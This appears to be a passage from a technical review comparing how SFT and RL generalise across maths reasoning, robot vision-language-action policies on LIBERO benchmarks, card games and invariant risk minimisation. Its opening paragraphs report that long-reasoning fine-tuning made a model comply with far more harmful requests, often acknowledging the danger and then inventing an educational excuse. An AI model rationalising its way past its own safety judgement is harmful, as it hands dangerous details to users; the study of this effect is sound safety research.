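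Training on maths solutions with long reasoning also made the models more willing to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B on 300 such requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. The base model fully complied with 20.0% of the requests, compared with 53.7% after training with long reasoning and 23.3% after training on the final solutions alone. Both training sets had the same questions and final solutions, so the reasoning must have caused most of the difference.

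The trained model often noted the danger in its reasoning, then found an excuse such as an educational purpose and gave the harmful details. A program that looked for phrases of this kind flagged 6.3% of the base model's responses and 67.3% after training with long reasoning. Longer reasoning gives the program more text to search, so length may explain part of the rise, but the increase in harmful answers does not depend on that count.

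### Matching the data between SFT and RL

Ren and colleagues also ran RL on the same maths questions, with the same number of updates as SFT. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, scoring 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond against 51.2% for the better RL run. But the SFT examples came from a larger model that could already reason at length, and the RL runs seem to have gone badly. The better run scored 19.7% on AIME 2024, whereas Huan and colleagues reached 55.7% with RL on the same base model. Ren and colleagues warn against reading their result as a general advantage for SFT.

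Hou and colleagues matched the amount of data more carefully. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 maths questions and tested it on 12 non-maths question sets. In RL, the model wrote eight answers to each question, so an SFT dataset with one correct answer per question has as many questions as RL but only about an eighth as many answers.

The researchers built larger SFT datasets in two sizes. The smaller had as many correct answers to each question as RL had produced, about 39,000 in total. The larger also matched the number of wrong answers, for a total of about 138,000. They made versions of each with answers from the RL-trained model and from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. The table gives the average score on the 12 tests.

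| SFT data | Answers from the RL-trained model | Answers from Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer per question | 38.7 | 34.9 |
| All rollouts matched | 43.7 | 36.7 |

The base model scored 33.8 and the RL model 43.8. Matching only the correct answers closed most of the gap between SFT and RL, and matching all rollouts closed the rest, but only when the answers came from the RL-trained model. With answers from Qwen3-14B, SFT remained 7 points behind RL. RL had already found a good way to answer, and SFT copied it. The comparison by Lin and colleagues has the same problem, since its reasoning examples also came from an RL-trained model.

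Adding wrong answers may have helped because most of their intermediate steps were sound. Two language models graded samples of them and judged the steps correct, or mostly correct, in 91% and 82% of cases. The wrong answers also seem to have been about as useful as additional correct ones, since the average hardly changed, at 43.4, when the researchers replaced about 10,000 of them with new correct answers.

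Mixing the two sources gave the highest score, 44.4, with 90% of the answers from the RL-trained model. The claim that SFT can generalise better than RL is based on this score, but the evidence supports a tie. The lead over RL is 0.6, which could easily be chance because each average has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions alone. The best mixture also differed in each set of experiments. In the smaller datasets, it was 70% from the RL-trained model. With another base model, Qwen3-8B, it was 50%, and the best SFT score was 42.6, compared with 42.5 for RL.

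More training steps do not explain the gain from more answers. When Hou and colleagues repeated a smaller set of answers for about the same amount of training, the results were worse than with the full set. The full set of 138,000 answers included each question eight times, usually with a different answer. This result and the finding that repeating 2,500 examples was better than using 20,000 once would both make sense if models benefit from returning to a question, and benefit more when the solution varies.

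### Rare methods

Hou and colleagues think larger datasets help because they include more ways of solving problems. They used Qwen3-32B to label the methods in each answer, merged similar labels, and counted 138 methods, including modular arithmetic, symmetry and proof by contradiction. A few methods were very common and many were rare. A dataset with one answer per question from the RL-trained model covered 101 methods, and one with eight answers per question covered 132.

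The researchers trained a model only on answers that used the more common methods, to test whether the rare ones mattered. On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question and many subjects, this model used rare methods 455 times, 40 of them in correct answers, compared with 550 times, 108 of them in correct answers, for a model trained on the usual mixture. Training on rare methods made the model use them more, but these counts do not show how much those methods contributed to its overall score.

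The paper also proves a result for a very simple network with one attention layer. Each question has K correct solutions, one common and the rest rare, and each test prompt contains clues to only one of them. RL learns all the solutions about equally because each earns the same reward. SFT succeeds on a solution that makes up at least 1/log K of the training answers to its question, but is right at most half the time on a solution whose share is 1/K or less. If K were 100, these limits would be about 22% and 1%. A solution with a 22% share is hardly rare, so the theorem gives little evidence on whether a few extra examples of an unusual method are enough.

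### Scores that measure the form of the answer

Hou and colleagues' model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro and 0.8% on a variant called MMLU-Pro+ after SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per question. Guessing among ten options would give 10%, so bad reasoning alone can't explain these scores unless the model somehow avoided the right answers. Most of its answers must have been unfinished or in a form that the scoring program could not read.

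The base model's score has the same problem. Hou and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, while Ren and colleagues, who used the same evaluation software with their own prompt, report 34.8%. RL raised the score from 9.2% to 45.7%, but some of that rise probably came from the model answering in the expected format.

These two tests have a large effect on the comparison. Leaving them out and averaging the other ten gives a different picture.

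| Model | All 12 tests | Without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, answers from Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT, answers from the RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70% from the RL-trained model | 40.1 | 44.5 |

All three SFT models in this table were trained on only one answer per question. The best of them already matched RL on the ten remaining tests, so there was little gap for more data to close. The larger datasets may have helped mainly by teaching the model to finish its answers in a readable form. The evidence for rare methods also comes from the two MMLU-Pro tests, where a rise in correct answers could have the same cause.

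The HaluEval results raise a similar doubt about the study by Huan and colleagues. In this test, a model must answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a text contains false or invented information. Their SFT model scored 2.3%, although random answers would be right about half the time. Ren and colleagues' model scored 76.0% after one pass of similar training. But on the other three tests in that group, the SFT model still averaged 27.4 and the RL model 57.4, so some of the damage is probably real.

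A model that writes an essay when the prompt asks for "Yes" or "No" has failed to follow an instruction, and a user would have reason to complain. But this failure should not count as evidence that the model has lost its ability to reason about other subjects.

### Why the card game runs the other way

In the card game, accuracy under the new rule peaked early in SFT and then declined, while in maths training, performance on other subjects dipped early and then improved. Both early changes seem to come largely from the form of the answers. The card model's score rose as it learned a short, strict format and stopped making format errors. The maths model began to copy very long solutions, and its score fell until it could finish them.

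The later trends probably differ because the tests require different things. More practice improves a skill like checking work, which a model can also use on a science question, but it also strengthens a habit like counting a king as 10, which gives a wrong answer when a king is worth 13. A later decline is not inevitable when the prompt changes. Gu and colleagues saw a partial recovery when they tested renamed commands over eight passes, though a renamed command is an easier test than a new card value.

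The starting models were different too. Chu and colleagues used an instruction-tuned model, while Ren and colleagues used base models, which had less ability to lose. This can't be the main reason their long-run results differ, because maths training eventually improved the base models well beyond their starting scores.

Researchers have tested some of the possible explanations for SFT's failures on both kinds of task, and others only on new subjects.

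| Possible cause of SFT's failures | Tests on other subjects | Tests under a new card rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training stopped too early | Longer SFT turned most losses into gains | Longer SFT made results worse |
| No written reasoning in the examples | Adding it helped strong models | Adding it raised scores from about 6% or less to 86% |
| Fewer answers than RL | Matching RL closed the gap with answers from an RL-trained model | No test |
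| A weak starting model | Stronger Qwen3 models gained more | No comparison of sizes within one model family |

Of these, only written reasoning has helped in both settings. To find out whether the dip and recovery also occur in the card task, researchers could train a model on long reasoning under one card rule and test it on the new rule at every checkpoint.

Nobody has shown that matching SFT's data to RL's closes the gap after a rule change. Hou and colleagues did not test a rule change, and more data alone may not be enough. Eight different solutions to each hand would show the model more ways to reach 24, but if every solution counted a king as 10, a model that ignored the stated value would still fit the data.

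## Robots that carry on with the trained task

A robot policy is a model that chooses a robot's movements. Many developers now build one by fine-tuning a pretrained model on recorded demonstrations, and the best of these policies succeed in well over 90% of attempts at the tasks they trained on. But if a researcher asks for a different task in the same scene, the robot often carries out the old one. The Sokoban models kept using their old commands after training on a prompt that never varied. Robot instructions vary, but much of the standard training data pairs each scene with only one instruction, so the policy can identify the task from the picture alone.

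### From pictures and words to movements

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements of a robot arm. It usually starts from a vision-language model, which has learned to connect pictures with text. Developers then train it with SFT on demonstrations, which are recordings of the images and movements as a person steers the arm through a task. In use, the model outputs a short series of movements, the arm carries out some of them, and the cameras supply new images for the next series.

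OpenVLA, an open model, represents movements as tokens, much like words. π0 and its successor π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, add a second network called an action expert, which produces continuous movements.

The most widely used test for these models is LIBERO, in which a simulated robot arm handles household objects. Researchers usually report results on four suites of ten tasks each, with 50 training demonstrations per task.

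| Suite | Example | What distinguishes the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Put the bowl on the stove | The goal, in one shared scene |
| Spatial | Put the bowl next to the plate on the plate | Where the bowl starts |
| Object | Put the ketchup in the basket | Which object to move, among different sets of objects |
| Long | Put both moka pots on the stove | Longer tasks in several scenes |

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that LIBERO tests policies on the same tasks they were trained on. The instructions, objects, surroundings and goals are identical, and the starting positions differ so slightly that a person can hardly see the difference. A policy can therefore get a high score by repeating a trained movement.

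### Changing one thing at a time

LIBERO-PRO starts from LIBERO's tasks and changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues ran 50 attempts per task. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over the four suites.

| What changed | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.0 | 92.3 | 96.5 |
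| Appearance of objects | 93.0 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| Wording | 97.3 | 90.5 | 95.8 |
| Surroundings | 68.0 | 38.8 | 52.8 |
| Positions | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| Task | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

(With changed positions, π0 did succeed in one attempt in ten on two of the 40 tasks, which the published averages leave out.)

New wording and new colours are surface changes, because the trained movement is still correct. A new task in the same scene is a rule change. Moving the objects fits neither category, because the instruction stays the same but the arm has to reach a different place. The policies did well when the trained movement still worked and badly when it did not. Their performance in new surroundings fell between the two.

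π0.5 was an exception for some of the changed positions. On the Goal suite, it succeeded in 88–98% of attempts at four tasks and in none at the other six. OpenVLA and π0 failed at all ten, so simply repeating the trained movement was probably not enough for those four. π0.5 seems to have located the objects in some new arrangements but not in others.

Zhou and colleagues also looked at individual movements. One trained task was to put the salad dressing in the basket. When the researchers replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the salad dressing and put nothing in its place, the robot followed nearly the same path and grasped at the spot where the dressing had been. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot made the same movement and put the salad dressing in the basket.

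Policies also had trouble combining tasks. One policy could put the bowl on the stove and turn the stove on separately, but consistently failed when instructed to do both.

### Did the policies receive the new instruction?

*RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) describes a fault that affects how we should read these scores. LIBERO-PRO puts the new instruction inside the task file, but its loader takes the instruction from the file's name, which stays the same, so many evaluation programs give the policy the old instruction. With these programs, the wording test repeats the original test. In the task test, the policy gets the old instruction but is scored on the new task, so a policy that followed its instruction perfectly would score close to 0.

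Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which instruction each published policy had received. They report a separate evaluation of π0.5 from the benchmark's online discussion page, but did not rerun it. In that evaluation, π0.5 succeeded in 4% of attempts at changed tasks when given the old instruction and 26% when given the new one. Its score on reworded instructions was still 96%.

The zeros for changed tasks may therefore exaggerate the problem. But a fall from about 97% to 26% is still very large, and the fault does not affect the results for changed positions, where the old instruction is still correct. The fault could explain the result with "xxx" if the researchers entered that nonsense in the task file.

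### When a steady score is a symptom

If a policy's score stays steady when instructions are paraphrased, as in Choi's tests, the policy may understand every rewording or ignore them all. To find out which, we need to test it with an instruction that calls for a different movement, or with no instruction.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran both tests in *LIBERO-Plus* after noticing that rewording the instructions made surprisingly little difference to the performance of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA. They considered whether the policy understood the new wording, matched a few keywords, or ignored the instruction. Keyword matching seemed unlikely, because performance hardly fell even when the rewording replaced the keywords.

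The policy's success on the Object suite hardly changed with a blank instruction, so it did not need the instruction there. In the goal-replacement test, the instruction named another object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object. This is much stronger evidence than a steady score under rewording, because it shows what the policy does when the picture and the instruction call for different movements.

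However, the evidence does not show that every VLA model ignores language. The rewordings in LIBERO-Plus reduced π0's success rate from 94.2% to 61.0%, whereas those in LIBERO-PRO reduced it by less than 2 percentage points. The LIBERO-Plus rewordings may be harder, or π0 may never have received the ones in LIBERO-PRO. Either way, π0 would not have lost 33 points on LIBERO-Plus if it ignored its instructions. It may use a familiar instruction as a label for a trained movement, which would make it sensitive to wording but still unable to do a new task.

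### Scenes that give the task away

Let v be the picture, ℓ the instruction and a the movement. For a policy trained with log loss, using the instruction as well as the picture can reduce the average loss by at most

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here I is the information the instruction adds about the movement once the picture is known, and H is the remaining uncertainty about the instruction. If every scene has one task, H is 0 and the instruction can't reduce the loss. If one scene serves ten equally common tasks, H is log 10, or about 2.3, at the start of an attempt.

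Even then, the uncertainty soon disappears, because once the arm is reaching for the drawer, the picture shows which task is under way. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related imbalance in robot data. Each demonstration pairs many different pictures and movements with a single instruction, so a policy has far more opportunity to learn from pictures than from language.

If this explanation is right, policies should ignore the instruction most on Object, where the set of objects identifies the task, and least on Goal, where ten tasks share a scene. Some results fit. The blank instruction did not hurt performance on Object, and when π0.5 received the new instruction for a changed task, it succeeded in 10% of attempts on Object and 22% on Goal. Fei and colleagues found that performance on Long dropped significantly with blank instructions, which they attribute to longer tasks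 needing more guidance. Ambiguous pictures may also have contributed, since three Long tasks involve putting two of the same four groceries in a basket.

Two other results do not fit this pattern. On Spatial, where the bowl's position largely identifies the task, π0.5 succeeded in 53% of attempts at changed tasks, more than on any other suite. All the training tasks in that suite move a bowl to a plate, so a new instruction may have needed only a small adjustment to a trained movement. Also, when the instruction is blank, Fei and colleagues describe a significant drop only on Long. Success on Goal should fall to about 10%, because without an instruction nothing should indicate which of its ten tasks to do. If performance on Goal held up, the pictures must contain some other clue, such as small differences in the starting positions.

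The low score on Goal also shows that a policy can use the instruction and still fail. A policy could learn ten instructions as ten labels, each for one movement, and would then have no movement for an eleventh instruction. Hou and Zhao (2026), whose LangGap benchmark changes the instruction but not the tabletop, say that LIBERO has only one task per layout. That describes Object well, but explaining the low score on Goal also requires something like this learning of instructions as labels.

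### Scores in 2026

Newer systems do better on LIBERO-Plus. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 91.8% with additional training data. But LIBERO-Plus mainly changes the camera, the lighting, the robot's starting pose and other conditions that leave the task the same, so a high score is little evidence of how well a system handles rule changes.

The table below gives success on LIBERO-PRO when positions or tasks change. RageVLA trains on rearranged demonstrations, and APT trains its action expert before introducing language. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed *Leap-VLA* mainly for faster control. The last row shows a reasoning model that Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained with RL in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*.

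| System | Original tasks | Changed positions | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, published scores | 96.5% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| π0.5, given the new instruction | – | 27% | 26% |
| Leap-VLA | 96.3% | 9.5% | 20.4% |
| APT, best version | – | 27% | 28% |
| RageVLA, smaller version | 96% | 59% | 52% |
| RL-trained reasoning model | 74.4% | 57.5% | 57.4% |

If the second row is right, the best version of APT does about as well as π0.5 on this benchmark. The published comparison makes APT's advantage look much larger because it gives π0.5 a score of about 1% on changed tasks.

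### Rearranging the demonstrations

Singh and Kanjilal tried to remove the link between a task and its layout. They cut each LIBERO demonstration into phases such as reaching, grasping and placing, and assigned each phase to one object. They then moved and rotated the objects and adjusted the gripper's path to match:

new gripper pose = (new object pose) × (old object pose)⁻¹ × (old gripper pose)

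A pose is a position and an orientation, written as a matrix. The formula keeps the gripper's movement the same relative to the object. For example, if the bowl moves 20 cm to the left without turning, the path for grasping it also moves 20 cm to the left. The researchers ran every new path in the simulator and kept only those that completed the task. They also moved tasks to other rooms and tables, and trained the model on 20 paraphrases of each instruction.

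The resulting training set had 132,610 examples, taken from 50 demonstrations of each of LIBERO's 130 tasks. A policy that always went to the same place would now fit the data badly. Results for changed tasks differ greatly between suites.

| System | Goal | Spatial | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, given the new instruction | 22% | 53% | 10% | 18% |
| APT, best version | 20% | 62% | 17% | 12% |
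| RageVLA, smaller version | 20% | 51% | 96% | 42% |

RageVLA's large lead on Object is good evidence for the explanation based on redundant instructions. A changed task on Object probably names another grocery that has its own training task, so the policy has already been trained to handle it and only has to stop relying on the original scene. On Goal, a changed task may combine an object and a destination that never occurred together in training, and training on new layouts doesn't prepare the policy for that.

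The lack of an advantage on Spatial may be because the layout still revealed much about the task. The researchers moved objects only a little in these tasks, since an instruction such as "pick up the bowl next to the plate" could become false if the bowl were moved freely.

RageVLA differs from π0.5 in its data and also in its inputs, which include a list of the objects and their positions from a separate vision system. To check whether the policy used this list, Singh and Kanjilal gave each object the position of another in the list and left the camera images unchanged. Success on Object in the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. A policy that only replayed trained movements would have been unaffected.

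In another test on the Object suite, the target object was moved 28 cm along one axis of the table. RageVLA succeeded in 86.5% of attempts and π0.5 in 10.5%. When the object was moved along the other axis, their success rates were 49.5% and 7%.

These tests show that RageVLA acts on the positions in its list, but they don't show how much of its success comes from the rearranged demonstrations, because the researchers never tested either one without the other. The vision system learned from exact object positions supplied by the simulator and recognises only LIBERO's objects, so using it on a real robot would require another source of labels.

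### Learning to move before learning to listen

Xu and colleagues think the action expert's starting point is part of the problem. It normally begins with random weights and learns from data in which the picture often predicts the movement without the instruction. They argue that it soon settles on this shortcut, and that its training signals then damage the language abilities of the pretrained model. Their method, action pretraining, is based on the factorisation

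π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ π₀(a | v) · L(ℓ | v, a)

where π is the finished policy, π₀ gives the movements that are likely from the picture alone, and L measures how well the instruction fits a movement. In the first stage, they train the action expert on pictures and movements only, without changing the vision-language model. In the second, they add the instruction and train the whole policy on it.

Training begins with a policy that can't read instructions. This stage is meant to teach the expert which movements are possible, so that the instruction is then needed only to choose among them.

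The clearest evidence comes from a simulated task of picking up objects, with random layouts and instructions. Xu and colleagues trained the same design with and without the first stage. Adding the first stage raised the success rate from 56% to 84% with unseen objects, and from 34% to 58% when the surroundings were also unseen. Both versions learned by imitating demonstrations, so the gain did not require reinforcement learning.

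On a real robot, APT picked and placed unseen objects in 17 of 20 attempts, compared with 11 of 20 for π0.5. When a single prompt asked for two tasks in a row, π0.5 nearly always failed, often because it kept putting objects in the box from the first task. APT usually went on to the second task.

### Teaching a policy when not to act

Ordinary demonstrations always show a task that the robot can complete, so they never teach it to stop. Yang and colleagues gave Leap-VLA instructions that named objects missing from the scene. The robot moved anyway on essentially every attempt, for example by picking up an unrelated plate or knocking over a bottle.

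They then built 240 training episodes by pairing existing scenes with instructions about objects that weren't there. The correct response was to stay still. After this training, the arm still moved in about 41% of frames when given such instructions. Adding examples of possible tasks in the same scenes, along with written reasoning about whether the instruction matched the picture, reduced this to 0%. The policy still completed all 20 attempts at possible tasks.

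The researchers also trained a separate check that could stop the robot before it acted. At first, all the mismatched training examples came from Goal scenes and all the matching ones from elsewhere, so the check learned to recognise the scene and blocked every attempt, including the possible tasks. Once the training data also contained possible instructions in Goal scenes, it blocked 166 of 180 mismatched attempts and none of the 20 possible ones. Relying on the scene is the same shortcut on a smaller scale, and varying the instruction within a scene largely removed it.

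### A reasoning model trained with RL

Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model, without demonstrations, by rewarding it for each LIBERO task it completed. Before each movement, the model receives the camera images, writes out its reasoning and gives the gripper's next pose. Ordinary control software then moves the arm to that pose. Training raised the success rate on LIBERO from 1.6% to 74.4%.

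The researchers then tested the RL-trained model on four of LIBERO-PRO's changes. It lost between 1 and 17 points on each, and lost the most on new positions and new tasks. π0.5 did better on the original tasks, reworded instructions and restyled objects, but the RL-trained model did much better when the movement had to change. It scored 57.4% on changed tasks, which Tang and colleagues compare with the 0.75% that Zhou and colleagues reported for π0.5. Its lead is still more than 30 points if the separate evaluation's figure of 26% is used instead.

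Even with RL, the model did not need to read the instruction in scenes with only one task. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model kept the base model's ability to read instructions and RL trained it to act on them. The written reasoning may have helped, as it did in the card game, by bringing the instruction into each decision.

But the systems differ in many ways besides the use of RL.

| | π0.5 | RageVLA, smaller version | RL-trained model |
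|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Original demonstrations | Rearranged demonstrations | Its own attempts |
| Parameters | 3.3 billion | 0.21 billion | 27 billion |
| Information about the scene | Camera images | Camera images and a list of object positions | Camera images |
| Reasoning before a movement | None | None | About 3,200 tokens |
| Output | A series of small movements | A series of small movements | The gripper's next pose |

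When the model was set to reason less, at about 860 tokens per movement, its success on the original tasks fell from 74.4% to 21.9%. But reasoning also makes the robot slow, taking about 4.3 seconds per movement even on very fast hardware. A strong base model may matter as much as the reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 80.6% of the original tasks at its highest reasoning setting, using the same interface and without the LIBERO training that Tang and colleagues gave their own model.

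Tang and colleagues did not compare their results with a version of Qwen3.8-27B fine-tuned on demonstrations, because they lacked suitable data and were concerned that SFT would harm the model's general abilities. The closest comparison of training methods is in LIBERO-Plus, which includes RIPT-VLA, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with further RL training. RIPT-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT scored within 3 points of each other on all seven kinds of change, including changes to the layout. However, OpenVLA-OFT already succeeded in 97.1% of attempts at the original tasks, so the policy had few failures to learn from during RL. Fei and colleagues' main comparison also did not include a changed task.

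## Playing cards and digits in new colours

Changing a card's suit colour is a surface change, because a red seven is worth the same as a black one. New colours hardly affected the robot policies in LIBERO-PRO, but in the card game the effect depended on the training method. Chu and colleagues trained their model on pictures of spades and clubs, then tested it on hearts and diamonds with the rule unchanged. RL improved its score on the red cards, and further SFT lowered it. These results do not show that the model had learned to read a card's value from its colour. In an experiment on coloured digits, by contrast, the researchers built such a link into the training data.

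### Red suits and new cities

Chu and colleagues also trained the model to navigate routes in New York, then tested it on 18 routes, two in each of nine cities. One of the cities was New York, but its two test routes were not in the training data. The table gives the percentages of hands solved and whole routes completed.

| Test | Shared start | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
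| Routes in nine cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

There were only 18 routes, so these percentages correspond to 3, 2 and 14 routes. The decline after SFT is a single route, which is almost no evidence of a real effect. The gain after RL is 11 routes, far too many to be due to chance. The best earlier system completed 44% of the routes.

RL models did much better on new streets than with new commands, where they completed at most about 1% of whole routes. The two tests used different routes, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is very large.

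### Reading the cards

The model's answer lists the four cards, then their values, then a formula, so the researchers could measure card recognition separately. Recognition improved with more RL and declined with more SFT, and the success rate rose and fell with it.

A small change in recognition accuracy can change the success rate a lot, because one misread card usually ruins the formula. If the model reads each card correctly with probability q, and its errors are independent, it reads all four correctly with probability q⁴, which is 66% when q is 0.9 and 41% when q is 0.8. If nothing else changed, a fall in q from 0.90 to about 0.79 would lower the success rate from 23.6% to 13.7%.

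Chu and colleagues suspect that SFT neglects card recognition, perhaps because the answers contain more reasoning tokens than recognition tokens, but they did not test this. In their printed examples, the list of cards is about as long as the formula, so the imbalance may be small.

The way SFT scores an answer may matter more than the number of tokens. During SFT, the model predicts each token given the correct earlier tokens. If it would have misread a king, the loss penalises that one token, and the model then trains on the formula as though it had read the king correctly. When the model writes its own answer, the same mistake carries through to the end. RL trains on complete answers, so it penalises the mistake's effect on the whole answer.

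In the image version of the game, the RL reward also included an extra 1.5-point deduction when the model misread the cards. This weakens the paper's claim that a reward based on outcomes improved the model's vision, because part of the reward depended on recognition itself. Running RL without the deduction would test the claim, and giving the card tokens more weight in SFT would test the explanation about neglected tokens.

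SFT with images also did badly on the training task, so some of the failure on red cards may be a general failure to read cards. The gap in performance between black and red cards at the same checkpoint would best measure the effect of colour.

### Would a red seven look like another card?

Every card used in SFT was black, so the training data did not link colour to value. The model could still have learned to depend on features that only the training cards had, such as dark symbols on a white background. The test also changed the shapes of the suit symbols, because hearts and diamonds look different from spades and clubs.

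A direct test would take a card that the model reads correctly, perhaps a black seven of spades, change only its colour, and compare the values the model reads before and after.

| Reading after the card turns red | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Still 7 | Colour does not matter here |
| Sometimes 7, otherwise a variety of values | The unfamiliar colour makes the card harder to recognise |
| Usually the same wrong value | Colour may affect the value the model reads |

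A shift in the same direction across many ranks would be much better evidence of a link between colour and value than a repeated error on one rank. An error on one rank would not be enough, because the model might be mistaking a red seven for another card that looks similar.

*Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) describes a way to make such images. The researchers outlined objects with a segmentation program and changed their hue while keeping the texture and shading. This gave them 575 recoloured pictures, each paired with an original. The method would need a small adjustment for playing cards, because black ink has no hue to change.

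The pattern of errors also matters in models that have not been fine-tuned on a task. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability* (2026) showed objects in grey to three vision-language models and asked for the visible colour. The models were right only 14.9–23.4% of the time. The paper suggests that they either expected the object's usual colour or preferred certain answers. Answering "yellow" for a grey banana and "red" for a grey strawberry would favour the first explanation, while answering "white" for both would favour the second.

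### Digits whose colour predicts the label

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built a dataset in which colour does predict the answer. They started with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and gave 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other. They then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so a model that recognised every digit would be right only 75% of the time.

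Next they coloured each digit red or green according to its final label, with some exceptions. They made the link between colour and label stronger in one of the two training sets than in the other, and reversed it in the test set.

| Rule | First training set | Second training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Use the colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

Colour is right 85% of the time on average in training, so it beats shape by 10 points. A model could also combine them, but this would not improve its accuracy. Shape and colour point to different labels in 32.5% of the training images:

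0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.325

Colour is right and shape is wrong in 21.25% of all images (0.25 × 0.85), which is about 65% of the images where the two disagree. The most accurate rule therefore always follows colour. In the test, colour is right only 10% of the time, so that rule is wrong on 90% of the images.

The table compares this calculation with the experiment. Plain training, or empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over both training sets together.

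| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Plain training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible use of shape | 75% | 75% |

With plain training, the network scored more than 85% on the training images, so it must have memorised some of the randomly flipped labels. Its test score was a little above 10%, so it also made some use of shape. But it relied mostly on colour, which predicted the training labels better than shape did.

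The shortcut here was more accurate than the intended solution, unlike the constant rule in the card game, so making the network use shape lowered its score on the training data.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that would find the stable feature without being told which one it was. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses the differences between training sets, which the paper calls environments. It looks for a representation Φ of the input for which one classifier w is the best choice in every environment. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, the aim is to minimise

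Σ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w minimising Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) in every environment e

The coloured digits show why this should work. Suppose labels, colours and shapes are all coded as +1 or −1, and the model predicts the label by multiplying one feature by a number c. With squared loss, the best c is the share of images on which the feature matches the label minus the share on which it doesn't. For colour, that is 0.6 in the first training set and 0.8 in the second, so no single value is best in both. For shape, it is 0.5 in both.

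The full problem is hard to solve because it has one minimisation inside another. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at w = 1 and adds a penalty:

Σ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken with respect to w at w = 1

The gradient is 0 if rescaling the model's predictions slightly would not reduce the loss in that environment. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

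For example, if the loss is half the squared error, a model that uses colour with c = 0.7 has gradients of 0.07 and −0.07 in the two training sets, so its penalty is 0.0098λ. Before the penalty, its loss over both sets is 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the shape model, which has no penalty. The shape model therefore has the lower total only if λ is more than about 24. *Fishr* (2021) reports that the actual experiment used a λ of about 91,257 and that the IRM researchers chose their settings from 50 random trials.

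### Later evidence on IRM

The settings turned out to be a serious problem. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared plain training with eight other methods, including IRM, on seven image datasets. For the coloured digits, the researchers held out each of the three environments in turn and averaged the test scores.

| How the researchers chose the settings | Plain training | IRM |
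|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM had a large advantage only when the researchers chose its settings using images from the test environment. A developer preparing for unknown conditions would not have those images. In held-out images from the training environments, colour is still linked to the label, so they favour settings that make the model rely on colour.

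With settings chosen on held-out training images, plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy across all seven datasets and IRM averaged 66.0%. None of the eight methods beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average, however the researchers chose the settings.

There are also theoretical objections to IRM. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) analyses a two-feature version of the digit problem, with the numbers changed so that shape was right 90% of the time and colour 80% and 75% in the two training environments. When the test reversed the link between colour and label, the simplified objective behind IRMv1 gave a loss of 0.38, against 0.28 for plain training and 0.18 for the original form of IRM. All three models chose the same labels and differed only in their confidence, so their accuracy was equal. The example still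 shows that the practical version of IRM can keep using colour.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, in a simple linear model, the method finds the right predictor if there are more training environments than features whose link to the label varies. Otherwise, it relies on some of those features. The coloured digits are an unusually favourable case, with one such feature and two training environments. Photographs can differ in background, lighting, camera and much else, and a developer may have only a few sources of data.

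For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can look almost ideal in the training environments and still behave like one produced by plain training when the test data are different enough. Its accuracy is close to 0 if the misleading links are reversed. They prove only that such a predictor exists, not that training will usually find it. But *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) found that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and can overfit to spurious features.

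IRM would not have helped with the playing cards, because it assumes that spurious correlations vary between the training environments (*Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, 2026). If every card is black, colour is the same in every environment, however a developer divides the cards.

A developer who already knows that colour is irrelevant can use a simpler remedy and colour the training images at random. For the digits, this would reduce the accuracy of the colour rule to 50% and leave the shape rule at 75%, so plain training would favour shape. This is similar to how Lin and colleagues varied the command names in Sokoban.

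### Why training prefers the easier feature

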